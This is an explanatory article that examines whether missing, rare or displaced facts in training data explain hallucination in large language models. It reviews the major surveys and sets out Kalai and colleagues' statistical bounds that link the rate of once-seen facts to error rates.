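# Training-data gaps and rare facts as explanations of hallucination in large language models

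## What the explanation claims

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT, writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. These models sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as truths, an error researchers call hallucination. One common explanation is that the relevant fact was missing from the text the model learned from, or appeared there too rarely for the model to learn it.

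Suppose a man named Tobias Darwin was born in Louth and kept bees in Victorian Lincolnshire. A user asks a chatbot where he was born, and it answers "Shrewsbury" with no sign of doubt. Errors of this kind are common.

Real models also give false answers about real people. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. When asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, three chatbots each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year.

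A model acquires most of its facts in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge corpus. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article accompanying the paper, explains that the corpus doesn't label statements as true or false, so the model sees only examples of fluent language. Developers then fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller set of examples, often questions with example answers. The question about Tobias is closed-book, meaning that the chatbot has no text or search engine to consult and must answer from what it learned in training. In a grounded task, the request comes with a text, table or graph, and the answer must follow from it.

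### What counts as a hallucination

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defined hallucination as output that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". This suited systems that summarised or translated a source text. A chatbot often has no source text, and in a January 2024 update Ji and colleagues widened the term to include output that departs from world knowledge. OpenAI describes hallucinations as "plausible but false statements". A definition that covers both uses is fluent output that is false or unsupported by the text given to the model.

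The survey also distinguishes intrinsic errors, which contradict the source, from extrinsic errors, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. In its news summarisation example, the source article reports that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have begun. A summary that dates the Ebola approval to 2021 contains an intrinsic error. The claim that China has started COVID-19 vaccine trials is extrinsic. Extrinsic output can be true, and Ji and colleagues note that it sometimes adds useful background.

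The missing-fact explanation fits closed-book falsehoods, such as the chatbot's answer about Tobias's birthplace, better than it fits errors like the one in the Ebola summary. The user's question didn't include the birthplace, so the chatbot could draw only on its training. The article being summarized did include the year 2019, so a shortage of training text about Ebola is a poor explanation for why the summary said 2021.

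How much the explanation covers depends partly on how hallucination is defined. In *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) redefine an extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data. They describe a model whose data end in September 2023. Asked in late 2024 for the most recent Summer Olympics, it names Tokyo, when the right answer is Paris. Bang and colleagues count this as a failure of factuality but not a hallucination, since the answer is consistent with the training data. Under the wider definition it is a hallucination, and a gap in the data explains it completely. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that the choice of definition directly shapes what a test measures.

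### The long tail

Rarity matters as an explanation because most facts are rare. In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) ranked the entries of several databases by popularity, measured by votes or views where available and otherwise by the number of recorded facts or works. They then divided each ranking into three bands, each with about a third of the total popularity.

| Entries | Head | Torso | Tail | Share of entries in the tail |
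|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titles in IMDb, a film database | 767 | 4,113 | 7,536,482 | 99.94% |
| People in IMDb | 34,903 | 87,645 | 7,111,496 | 98.31% |
| Books in Goodreads, a readers' site | 3,150 | 7,304 | 126,134 | 92.35% |
| Entries in DBpedia, which draws on Wikipedia | 103,564 | 1,255,113 | 6,600,206 | 82.93% |

On IMDb, the 767 titles with the most votes have as many in total as the 7.5 million with the fewest, so the average title in the first group has nearly ten thousand times as many votes as the average title in the second. Distributions of this shape follow a power law, and the many items that get little attention are called the long tail.

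Votes are only a proxy for how often the training text states a fact. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used a closer measure, the relevant document count, which is the number of training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about the birthplace of the poet Dante, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Such a document may not say that Dante came from Florence, but a document that names only one of the two is much less likely to. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained small models on Wikipedia after marking which entities each passage mentions. The models' accuracy tracked joint mentions of subject and answer more closely than it tracked the subject's page views.

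Researchers also do not agree on where the tail begins. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, found no single accepted definition in the literature. *Head-to-Tail* places all but 4,880 IMDb titles in the tail. *TailNLG* (2026), a test built on the Wikidata database, defines the head more broadly, as the top fifth of entities, which account for four fifths of all recorded claims. Findings about "long-tail facts" may therefore concern quite different facts, depending on the definition used.

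Rarity also does no harm when a model can use a pattern instead of recalling the fact. Spelling and bracket matching follow rules, and OpenAI observes that errors in them disappear as models grow. But a program that had to tell a pet's birthday from its photograph would keep making mistakes however advanced it was, because birthdays follow no rule. Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary, and the explanation is about them. Tobias's birthplace is arbitrary, so no amount of general knowledge about beekeepers will show that he was born in Louth.

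### Absent, rare or displaced

Someone who blames the training data for the answer "Shrewsbury" may mean that the correct fact was absent from the data, that it was too rare, or that a more common fact displaced it.

The simplest claim is that the fact is missing from the training data. No document in the corpus gives Tobias's birthplace, because nobody published it, the collectors missed the page, or the fact is newer than the corpus. Bang and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. Asked about it, a model praises its unique collection of novels. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) built 62,411 such cases by recombining parts of real names into new ones, such as "Battle for Wagner" and "levamisole dermatitis", and discarding any that occurred even once in a corpus of 3.4 billion documents. For most of the models tested, that corpus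 is a stand-in for the actual training data, so the names are very likely, but not certain, to be absent from what those models were trained on.

The full test covered six small open models. When asked what an invented name meant, they gave an answer 33.4% of the time on average. Across all question types, the rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The same facts were missing for every model, so their absence cannot explain a tenfold difference between models. The test also differs from Tobias's case in that the right reply to a question about the Battle for Wagner is that there was no such battle, whereas the question of where Tobias came from has a true answer.

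According to the rarity explanation, the model saw the fact in training, but too few times to learn it. For example, the corpus included a parish newsletter that gave Louth as Tobias's birthplace, but one reading was not enough. According to Badhe and colleagues, each training step adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the current text more probable, so the expected push towards a fact is proportional to how often the corpus contains it. A fact that appears constantly is steadily reinforced, while one that appears once gets a single small push, which later text can overwrite. Absence is therefore the bottom of a scale, with no sharp threshold above which the model reliably recalls a fact.

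In displacement, a model gives a more common fact in place of a similar, rarer one. When Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, it named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title, instead of Stuart Woods. *PretrainRL* (2026) holds that such errors occur when the true answer has a low probability and a false one has a high probability. It attributes this to an imbalance in which one fact may be hundreds of times as frequent as a similar one. "Shrewsbury" fits the pattern well, because Charles Darwin was born there. If displacement is the cause, the error depends on the ratio between the two facts' frequencies, so more pages about Charles would make the error about Tobias more likely, even if the number of pages about Tobias stayed the same. Rarity alone would not have this effect.

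The three claims can all be true. A model trained on no text about Tobias may still answer "Shrewsbury" because that town appears most often near the name Darwin in its training data. But the claims imply different remedies, and an experiment that supports one does not necessarily support the others.

Noise differs from a gap because the training data contain the falsehood itself. A careless family-history site put Tobias in Shrewsbury, and the model learned the error. A developer would fix noise by removing the bad documents and a gap by adding missing ones. Ji and colleagues' account of data-related causes centres on training examples whose target text goes beyond its source, but they also give a case of noise from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Asked what cold weather tells us about global warming, the older model GPT-3 answered that global warming is a hoax.

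Bang and colleagues list "unseen or limited knowledge" and "contradictory or noisy training data" as separate sources of error. They do not count a falsehood as a hallucination if some part of the training data supports it. Kalai and colleagues treat noise ("garbage in, garbage out") as an additional factor. In their main argument, they assume a corpus free of errors and still conclude that models will make some. If they are right, removing every error from the data would not solve the problem of gaps.

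### Wrong answers and abstentions

If the chatbot had replied that it did not know where Tobias came from, it would still have lacked the same fact, but it would not have hallucinated. Sun and colleagues therefore sort replies into correct, hallucinated and missing, where "missing" means that the model abstained, for example by answering "unsure". The three shares add up to 100%, but accuracy alone does not show how the replies that aren't correct divide between hallucinated and missing.

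OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%, so by this measure they had about the same factual knowledge. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 75% of the questions, compared with 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, because the newer model declined to answer about half the questions while o4-mini answered almost all of them.

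Rarity can lower a model's accuracy without raising its hallucination rate, and can even lower both. In the 2023 tests by Sun and colleagues, which let models answer "unsure", GPT-4's accuracy fell from 40.3% on popular (head) entities to 19.0% on obscure (tail) ones. Its hallucination rate also fell, from 23.3% to 15.9%, because it abstained far more often. For Llama 2, an open model from the same period, accuracy fell from 16.2% to 6.1%, but the hallucination rate rose from 30.3% to 38.6%.

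The split persists in the models of late 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%. Its net score of 67, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which gives a hallucination rate above 50%. Two Gemini 4 models have a rate of 4%. "Hallucination rate" has two meanings in this literature, so the figures from *AA-Omniscience* and *Head-to-Tail* are not comparable.

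### Five predictions

If gaps and rarity in the training data cause hallucination, the following should be true.

1. Accuracy rises with a fact's count. The more training documents mention both Dante and Florence, the likelier a model is to know where Dante came from.
2. Changing the count changes accuracy. Questions about obscure things might be hard for some other reason, so a correlation is not enough. Deleting the relevant documents and training the model again should make it worse at those questions, and adding documents should make it better.
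3. Well-covered facts are not hallucinated. Kalai and colleagues write that large models "seldom err" on Einstein's birthday.
4. Supplying the missing fact removes the error. With a parish record that names Louth in the request, the chatbot should answer "Louth".
5. Hallucination rates across domains follow coverage. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, offers a lower bound meant to show why models should hallucinate some types of fact more than others. Subjects that the corpus covers thinly should fare worst.

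The predictions about accuracy are easier to satisfy. A model that abstained on every rare question would satisfy both without hallucinating. The explanation is more likely to fail on its prediction about well-covered facts, which is that a model should make no errors where its training data has no gaps. The evidence reviewed in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) suggests a rival possibility, that a model can hold a fact and still fail to retrieve it, compare it with others or apply it to the question. Displacement complicates the same prediction, since even a fairly common fact may have a much more common neighbour.

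## What the surveys say, from Ji et al. to 2026

Later authors cite Ji and colleagues' survey for both the definition of hallucination and its causes. Most of the survey covers systems built for particular tasks, such as summarising an article or turning a table into a sentence. The main data problem Ji and colleagues found in these systems was a mismatch between the input and the target output in a training example, rather than missing facts.

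### Causes in the original survey

Each training example for such a system pairs a source with a reference, which is the output the system should learn to produce. Ji and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with WIKIBIO, a dataset for generating short biographies. Each source is the infobox of a Wikipedia article (the panel of names, dates and places), and the reference is the article's first sentence. The survey cites Dhingra and colleagues, who found that 62% of these first sentences contain information missing from the infobox.

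Suppose an article about Tobias Darwin has an infobox that gives only his name and dates, while its first sentence calls him a beekeeper from Louth. A system trained on thousands of such infobox-sentence pairs learns to supply an occupation and a birthplace whether or not the infobox mentions them.

This is nearly the reverse of a data gap, because the reference contains information that its source lacks, so the remedies differ. Ji and colleagues describe annotators who cut phrases that the source does not support, and programs that score the training pairs and discard the worst. They also describe adding outside knowledge to the input, but mainly to help the system interpret the source.

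Some mismatch is deliberate. A chatty dialogue system is more engaging if it can offer relevant facts the user did not mention, but a system trained on such conversations inevitably produces some extrinsic hallucinations.

The other data problem the survey identifies is duplication. Lee and colleagues found that repeated examples in a pretraining corpus bias a model towards reproducing phrases memorised from them.

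Better data would not be enough, according to Ji and colleagues. They cite Parikh and colleagues, who found that systems still hallucinate when source and reference hardly diverge. The survey therefore turns to how systems learn and how they generate text:

- Poor representations. The encoder, the part of the system that reads the source, may learn false associations and so misinterpret what it reads.
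- Decoding errors. The decoder, which writes the output, may attend to the wrong part of the source and mix up two similar people or places. It may also choose words partly at random, to vary the text. Dziri and colleagues found that top-k sampling, which picks from the k likeliest next words, goes with more hallucination. Ji and colleagues conjecture that the randomness is to blame.
- Exposure bias. During training, the decoder predicts each word from the correct preceding words. In use, it has to continue from its own, so one mistake can lead to others, especially in a long text.
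- Preference for memorised knowledge. Longpre and colleagues found that large pretrained models favour what they memorised over the text in front of them. A model that read "Louth" in a parish record and still answered "Shrewsbury" might be making this error.

Ji and colleagues don't tie any of these causes to how rare a fact is. In the last one, the hallucination comes from something the model did learn.

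### What the 2024 update added

Long-tail facts are more prominent in the survey's section on large language models, which Ji and colleagues updated in January 2024. They first appear in its discussion of hallucination tests. Ji and colleagues reason that models easily memorise frequent facts and basic common sense from such large training corpora, so test designers concentrate on rare facts. They find these by counting mentions in a corpus, consulting website traffic, choosing recent events or turning to specialist fields such as medicine.

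The survey cites no measurement for the premise that models easily memorise frequent facts. A test of only rare facts also cannot show that rarity causes errors, because it has no common facts for comparison. Ji and colleagues also describe making a test hard by collecting questions likely to mislead a model. TruthfulQA is their main example, and the misconceptions it tests may be very common in the training data.

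Ji and colleagues then name hallucination in "long-tail and low-resource domains" as an open challenge. They want researchers to look beyond medicine, law and finance to languages with little written text and to recent events, which few documents yet cover. They warn that a method that reduces hallucination in a well-resourced language may not work in another.

The update comes closest to the missing-fact explanation when it discusses what models can know. Ji and colleagues write that no corpus, however large, can contain all the world's knowledge, so developers must teach models to say "I don't know". They add that this is difficult because abstention is not an explicit part of the pretraining text.

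The point about the corpus is hard to dispute, but it shows only that every model will lack some facts. The remedy Ji and colleagues propose for this makes the model abstain more often but doesn't supply the missing facts.

Their advice on pretraining data is mostly about quality. They recommend using credible sources and removing unreliable text, and they note that the developers of Llama 2 drew more heavily on the most factual sources. They also suggest that small models trained on tightly controlled text, such as phi-1.5, would let researchers study how pretraining data affect hallucination. They leave open questions such as how hallucination varies with the amount of data and whether it has a lower bound.

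The survey therefore gives weak support to a general long-tail theory. It gives good reason to attribute hallucination to mismatched training examples when a system works from a source. Its section on large language models notes growing interest in rare facts but reports no experiment in which hallucination rises as facts become rarer. Kalai and Vempala's argument does concern rare facts, but they cite the survey for the point that training data contain falsehoods.

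### Causes in the later surveys

Reviews that were about large language models from the start give missing knowledge a larger role, though they disagree on how large. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucination to four sources. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) lists ten causes by the stage at which each arises. Badhe and colleagues address the narrower question of how models lose rare knowledge.

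| Survey | Causes listed | Place of missing or rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Mismatched or duplicated data; faults in training and text generation | An open challenge, in the section on large language models |
| Zhang and colleagues | Missing or false knowledge; overconfidence; flawed alignment with human preferences; the method of choosing words | Half of the first cause |
| Badhe and colleagues | Pretraining; limits on how the model represents facts; fine-tuning; text generation | The subject of the whole paper |
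| Lamba and colleagues | Three causes in the data, three in training and four in text generation | No separate entry; the nearest are "inadequate or low-quality data" and "extrapolation beyond training data" |

The first explanation Zhang and colleagues list combines gaps with noise, because a model may lack the relevant knowledge or may have absorbed something false. They cite experiments in support, but these support different conclusions. One is *Head-to-Tail*, which they cite as showing that models perform poorly on less popular facts. That finding is about accuracy, and GPT-4's abstentions in the same test show that lower accuracy need not mean more hallucination.

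In another experiment they cite, by McKenna and colleagues, familiarity caused the error. Models had to judge whether one statement follows from another, and they answered "yes" more often when the second statement was in their training data. For example, a model might answer that "Charles Darwin visited Shrewsbury" implies he was born there, because its training data included his birthplace, and adding documents about his birth would not correct the error.

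Badhe and colleagues give the most detailed account of rarity. They say that a rare fact has only a weak effect on a model during training, and that training also favours generic answers. If a model is told that someone was born in eighteenth-century France, it may do better on average by predicting "peasant" than by learning who the person was. Rare names also tend to break into many small pieces when software prepares text for a model, which makes them harder to learn as units. A model may also store a rare fact but produce it only when the question closely resembles the original text.

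Not all of these losses lead to hallucination. Badhe and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning that penalizes wrong answers can teach a model to hedge or abstain on obscure questions. Such a model leaves out some rare facts it could have stated, but it also makes fewer false claims.

Their evidence is also uneven. They support the claim that models answer fewer questions correctly about rare facts with Kandpal and colleagues' document counts, which are directly relevant. They give three references for the claim of a "strong inverse correlation" between a fact's frequency and the hallucination rate. One is the March 2023 journal version of Ji and colleagues' survey, which predates the update on large language models and does not establish any such correlation. Another, by Azaria and Mitchell, is about whether a model's internal state reveals that a statement is false. A later passage cites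 something more relevant, a proposed "log-linear law" under which errors increase as a fact's popularity falls.

Lamba and colleagues offer little evidence in their survey that gaps in training data cause hallucination. They write that problems in the data "primarily introduce factual gaps and biases", and give the example of a model that states a population for the city of Atlantis. Alongside this example they cite a study by Miao and colleagues, which is about overconfidence in machine translation. In their summary table, they cite a study of summarisation for "inadequate or low-quality data". Ji and colleagues had already documented mismatched examples for this kind of task.

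They do cite Kandpal and colleagues, whose study counted documents for questions like the one about Dante, but they describe it as a summarisation experiment that found faults in XSum, a dataset of news summaries. Their account of rare facts therefore omits the findings of the most relevant experiment in their bibliography. Their selection of papers was also narrow. Of the 112 papers that passed a first screening, they excluded 58 because they could not obtain the full text, and they ended with 30.

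The lists look more alike than they are. All four surveys blame the way models choose words, for example, but they disagree about what goes wrong:

- Ji and colleagues suspect too much randomness. Zhang and colleagues agree, citing a finding by Shi and colleagues that greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest next word, beats random sampling on several tests.
- Lamba and colleagues count greedy decoding itself among the causes, because an early error can shape everything that follows.
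- Badhe and colleagues object to top-k sampling because it discards unlikely words, and the correct answer to an obscure question may be among them.

A developer who followed the first view would make word choice less random, while one who followed the last would let the model choose unlikely words more often.

### Shared sources

Even if the surveys agreed completely, their agreement would not be independent evidence, because several surveys can cite the same experiment. Independent evidence would come from laboratories that run separate experiments and get the same result.

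The surveys' sources overlap considerably. Ji and colleagues' update and the survey by Zhang and colleagues both draw on *Head-to-Tail*. Badhe and colleagues and Lamba and colleagues both cite Kandpal and colleagues. All three later reviews also draw on Ji and colleagues' survey. Zhang and colleagues start from its definition of hallucination, Lamba and colleagues cite it when they attribute hallucination to training data, model design and text generation, and Badhe and colleagues cite it for the supposed correlation between hallucination and rarity.

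Mistakes can spread in the same way. A reader of both Badhe and colleagues and the survey they cite might count two sources for the correlation, when the older one does not provide it. A future review could also repeat the mistaken claim that Kandpal and colleagues studied news summaries. The surveys can direct readers to the experiments, but readers still have to judge the methods and results for themselves.

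### The explanation among students

Some people outside research also attribute hallucination to gaps in training data. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 final-year computer engineering students at one university why language models hallucinate, and 52 answered. Most of them blamed the way models generate text. In twenty comments, students blamed the training data, citing gaps in ten, errors in eight and bias in two. One student wrote that models lacking data on a topic "try to fill in the gaps by guessing".

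These answers show that the explanation is familiar, not that it is correct. The students wrote them online and could have looked up the question or asked a chatbot. At least one reported doing "some research" first. Their opinions may therefore come from the same literature as the surveys.

Gaps in the training data are also a poor explanation for some of the failures the students described, such as models ignoring an attached file or giving an incomplete or irrelevant reply. More facts in the training data would not make a model read the attachment. Shoufan and Esmaeil class such failures to follow instructions as "faithfulness hallucinations", a term they take from *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* by Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023).

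Shoufan and Esmaeil suggest that many students picture a chatbot as a search engine that makes something up when its database has no answer. They write that this picture can lead to the "flawed assumption" that complete training data would end hallucination. They cite Kalai and colleagues (2025) as showing that models can err even on well-represented information. That goes further than the main argument in Kalai and colleagues, in which the corpus is free of errors but can still have gaps.

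## The statistical argument that rare facts force errors

The surveys do not settle whether gaps in the training data alone would cause hallucination. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala assume that the training text contains no falsehoods, its source never changes, and the developer may use any kind of model and any training method. They prove that even under these ideal conditions, a model whose probabilities match how often statements occur in the source will state falsehoods. Its hallucination rate will be at least roughly the monofact rate, which is the number of facts seen exactly once divided by the total number of fact observations.

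In the proof, the errors come from facts that are missing from the training text altogether. The number of facts seen once matters because it indicates how much is missing. The result is easy to misread as a claim that models get the once-seen facts wrong.

### Estimating how much is missing

The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as Tobias Darwin's birthplace or, in Kalai and Vempala's example, what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. They see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, because the model can learn the rule and apply it to numbers it has never seen.

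A sample might contain 1,000 documents, each giving one person's birthplace. In 800 of them, the fact also appears elsewhere in the sample, as Charles Darwin's birth in Shrewsbury might. The other 200 give facts that appear only once. The missing mass is the probability that the next document from the same source gives a birthplace fact that the sample lacks. Nobody can measure it directly from the sample, because the sample doesn't contain the missing facts.

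The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, avoids this problem by counting the facts seen once. Suppose a reader sets aside one document at random and reads the other 999. The document will contain a new fact only if it is one of the 200 whose fact appears once in the sample, so the chance is 20%. The next document from the source has nearly the same chance of containing something new. The estimate is therefore 200/1,000, or 20%, which is also the monofact rate. Averaged over many samples of n documents, the estimate exceeds the true missing mass by no more than 1/n, or 0.001 here.

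A large corpus can still contain many facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala note that in data that follow a power law, a constant fraction of entities often appear exactly once, however large the dataset. The monofact rate can still fall as the corpus grows, because its denominator is the number of observations, not the number of entities.

### From missing facts to false statements

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to whole statements. They group statements by the probability a model gives them. The model is calibrated if, in each group, that probability equals the statements' average frequency in the source. Wording doesn't matter, so "born in Louth" and "a native of Louth" count as one statement.

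A model that only repeated birthplaces from the sample would never state a falsehood, but it would assign zero probability to statements that make up about 20% of the source. Its calibration error would be at least 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. To be calibrated, the model must assign about 20% of its probability to statements that are not in the sample.

Calibration constrains only the average probability in each group of statements, so a model could stay calibrated while shifting some probability from unseen statements to seen ones in the same group. This makes little difference to the error rate, because unseen statements vastly outnumber seen ones.

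Nearly all of the unseen statements are false. Tobias Darwin was born in only one of thousands of possible towns, and if no training document mentions his birthplace, nothing in the text indicates which one. Whether the model puts its probability on one town or spreads it over many, almost all of the 20% goes to false statements.

The formal result allows for imperfect calibration and unlucky samples:

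hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3q/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / n)

Here q is the largest possible ratio of facts to falsehoods, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and n is the number of documents. For 99% confidence, δ is 0.01, and the last two terms become 300q and about 6.2/√n.

With 1,000 documents, the sampling term 6.2/√n is 0.196, which nearly cancels the monofact rate of 0.200. So although 20% remains the best estimate, the proof's lower bound on the hallucination rate is at most 0.4%, even for a perfectly calibrated model. Accepting 50% confidence raises the bound only to about 8%. With a million documents and the same monofact rate, the sampling term shrinks to 0.006, and the bound is 19.4% before subtracting 300q.

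That last subtraction is large when there are few possible wrong answers. A birthday has only 364 wrong dates, so 300q is 0.82, and at 99% confidence the bound guarantees nothing unless the monofact rate is above 0.82. If the question is instead which of 40,000 towns Tobias was born in, 300q is less than 0.01.

Kalai and Vempala also show that the lower bound can't be much higher in general, because a nearly calibrated model can reach it. For the sample of birthplaces, their model would spread 80% of its probability evenly over the facts it has seen and 20% evenly over all the statements it has not seen. It would be useless as a chatbot, but it would hallucinate at most 20% of the time. It would also memorise every fact in the sample, including those it saw only once.

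### What the proof assumes

Some of the assumptions only simplify the mathematics, while others carry the argument:

- Clean data. Dropping this assumption does not rescue the model, because noise would be likely to add errors.
- Independent documents from an unchanging source. The Good-Turing estimate depends on this. If ten websites copy the parish newsletter, its one-off facts no longer count as one-offs, and the monofact rate falls although the corpus covers nobody new. Events after the collection date also make the estimate too low, because they add missing facts that no count of old documents can reveal.
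- One fact per document. This mainly keeps the notation short. However, Kalai and Vempala concede that models might hallucinate less when documents contain several facts, in which case the bound would not apply.
- No prompt. The bound describes a model that writes freely, so it does not give the share of users' questions that a chatbot gets wrong. That share depends on what users ask. A request to name the 15 Elves of San Salami has no true answer, while a request that already contains the facts leaves little to invent.
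- Far more falsehoods than facts. Without this, many guesses would be right. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions is correct about half the time.
- Regularity. After training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and the expected frequency of each in the source is the same. If the data contain patterns, a model can infer some facts it has not seen. Kalai and Vempala give the example of people who eat the same lunch every day.

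A relaxed form of regularity allows the most likely unseen statement to be up to r times as likely as the average one, which multiplies the term 3q/δ by r. When patterns are strong, r is large and the argument no longer guarantees errors.

If every unseen birthplace is equally plausible, as regularity assumes, the proof can't explain why a chatbot would place Tobias in Shrewsbury rather than Lima. It gives a reason to expect some false answer, but it doesn't support the idea that a more common fact displaces a rarer one.

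### Errors that the bound does not predict

Kalai and Vempala apply the bound separately to each type of fact. If half of all posts about lunch report something that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. It should invent a much smaller share of its references to books and articles. Authors want readers to find their work, so even an uncited paper tends to appear on a CV, an institutional page and several indexes. Few references should therefore be monofacts, and the bound gives no statistical reason for models to invent them.

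Yet models have often invented references. In one case, lawyers were fined $5,000 after submitting legal research with made-up cases. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, since a model must store many kinds of information besides titles. If so, the problem is not a gap in the data, and a developer could reduce it by letting the model search a database built from the same training text.

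The theorem sets only a lower bound on the hallucination rate, so a low monofact rate does not imply a low hallucination rate. Even when the bound is near zero, a model can make any number of errors from other causes. The theorem therefore does not establish the prediction that models will not hallucinate well-covered facts.

The bound also does not apply to grounded tasks. When a model summarises an article, it could in principle check each sentence against the article and discard those that don't match. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that such errors must occur.

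Despite the title of their paper, they also deny that hallucination is inevitable. A model that only writes "yay" never states a falsehood. A model can also write "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behave like an ordinary language model, and it loses less than seven bits of predictive accuracy per document, which is small for a long document. Good prediction therefore does not force a model to hallucinate, which is why the theorem relies on calibration.

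Further training can make a model less calibrated. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pretraining, and that reinforcement learning made it less so. Kalai and colleagues therefore claim that errors are inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. They describe a program that answers what it can from a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program makes no errors but is not calibrated. Whether developers train chatbots to behave more like it depends partly on whether their tests reward guessing.

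### Writing and judging

The 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* derives the bound from a more general result. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026), compares writing statements with judging them. A model that writes only valid statements must in some sense be able to tell them from errors, so a model that can't do this should also make mistakes when it writes.

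To make this precise, they imagine a test. Half of the items are valid statements drawn from the training source, and half are errors picked at random from all the possible ones. A language model can take this test without any extra training. It labels a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If V is the number of valid statements, then:

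error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − miscalibration

Miscalibration has a simpler definition here than in the earlier paper, namely the difference between the share of real text that scores above the threshold and the share of the model's own output that does. Anyone with access to the model and its training text can estimate it by sampling from both, but the earlier measure is impractical to compute for many models.

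Both kinds of mistake on the test have consequences for writing:

- If the model labels an error as valid, it gives that error a probability above 1/E. The same error makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate in writing as to the error rate in judging.
- If the model labels valid statements as errors, it gives each of them a probability of 1/E or less. A calibrated model gives all its low-probability statements together the same total that they have in the source. The valid ones can account for at most V/E of this total, so the rest must go to errors.

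Suppose a fifth of the test concerns facts that the model had no way to learn. It can only guess on those items, so it gets half of them wrong. Even if it makes no other mistakes, it misjudges a tenth of the test. Its error rate in writing must be at least twice that, less the small terms, which gives the same 20% as the birthplace example.

The inequality also covers errors that are not caused by missing facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. They suggest that such models struggle with this task because they represent text as chunks of several letters rather than as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which first spells the word out, counts correctly. A model that represents a problem badly will misjudge statements about it and make errors when it writes, even if its training data is complete. The inequality predicts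 few spelling mistakes because models judge spelling well.

### Questions and abstention

Kalai and colleagues then extend the result on arbitrary facts to questions. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers. Each training example pairs a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know", and both count as valid. A question is a singleton if the training data answer it exactly once. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%:

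error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

Here m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays, 2/m is 2/364, or about 0.005, so this version avoids the earlier bound's difficulty with them. However, its sampling term is larger. With 1,000 examples, the term is 2.4 and the bound guarantees nothing. With a singleton rate of 20%, the guaranteed error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 19% for a billion. Kalai and colleagues write that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, pretrained models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The bound guarantees this only approximately, and only for very large training sets.

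The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, starts from the fact that if no training example answers a question, the finished model cannot depend on the answer. The proof can therefore treat Tobias's birthplace as if it were drawn at random from the candidate towns after training. However the model rates those towns, it will on average do no better than chance.

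According to the supplement, a model can achieve perfect accuracy on questions that the training data answer by memorising the answers. This includes questions answered only once, so if the parish newsletter is in the corpus, nothing in the theorem prevents a model from learning that Tobias came from Louth. The theorem supports the claim that absent facts cause errors, although the article's abstract could suggest that singletons themselves are the problem, since it lists "one-off details" among the facts that yield unavoidable errors. Only experiments can show whether a model also fails to learn a fact it has read once.

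To show how close a model can get to the lower bound, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated one that memorises every answer in its training data. When the data do not answer a question, the model says "I don't know" as often as the source does for that question and otherwise guesses. It can therefore still make errors, even though "I don't know" is always a valid answer.

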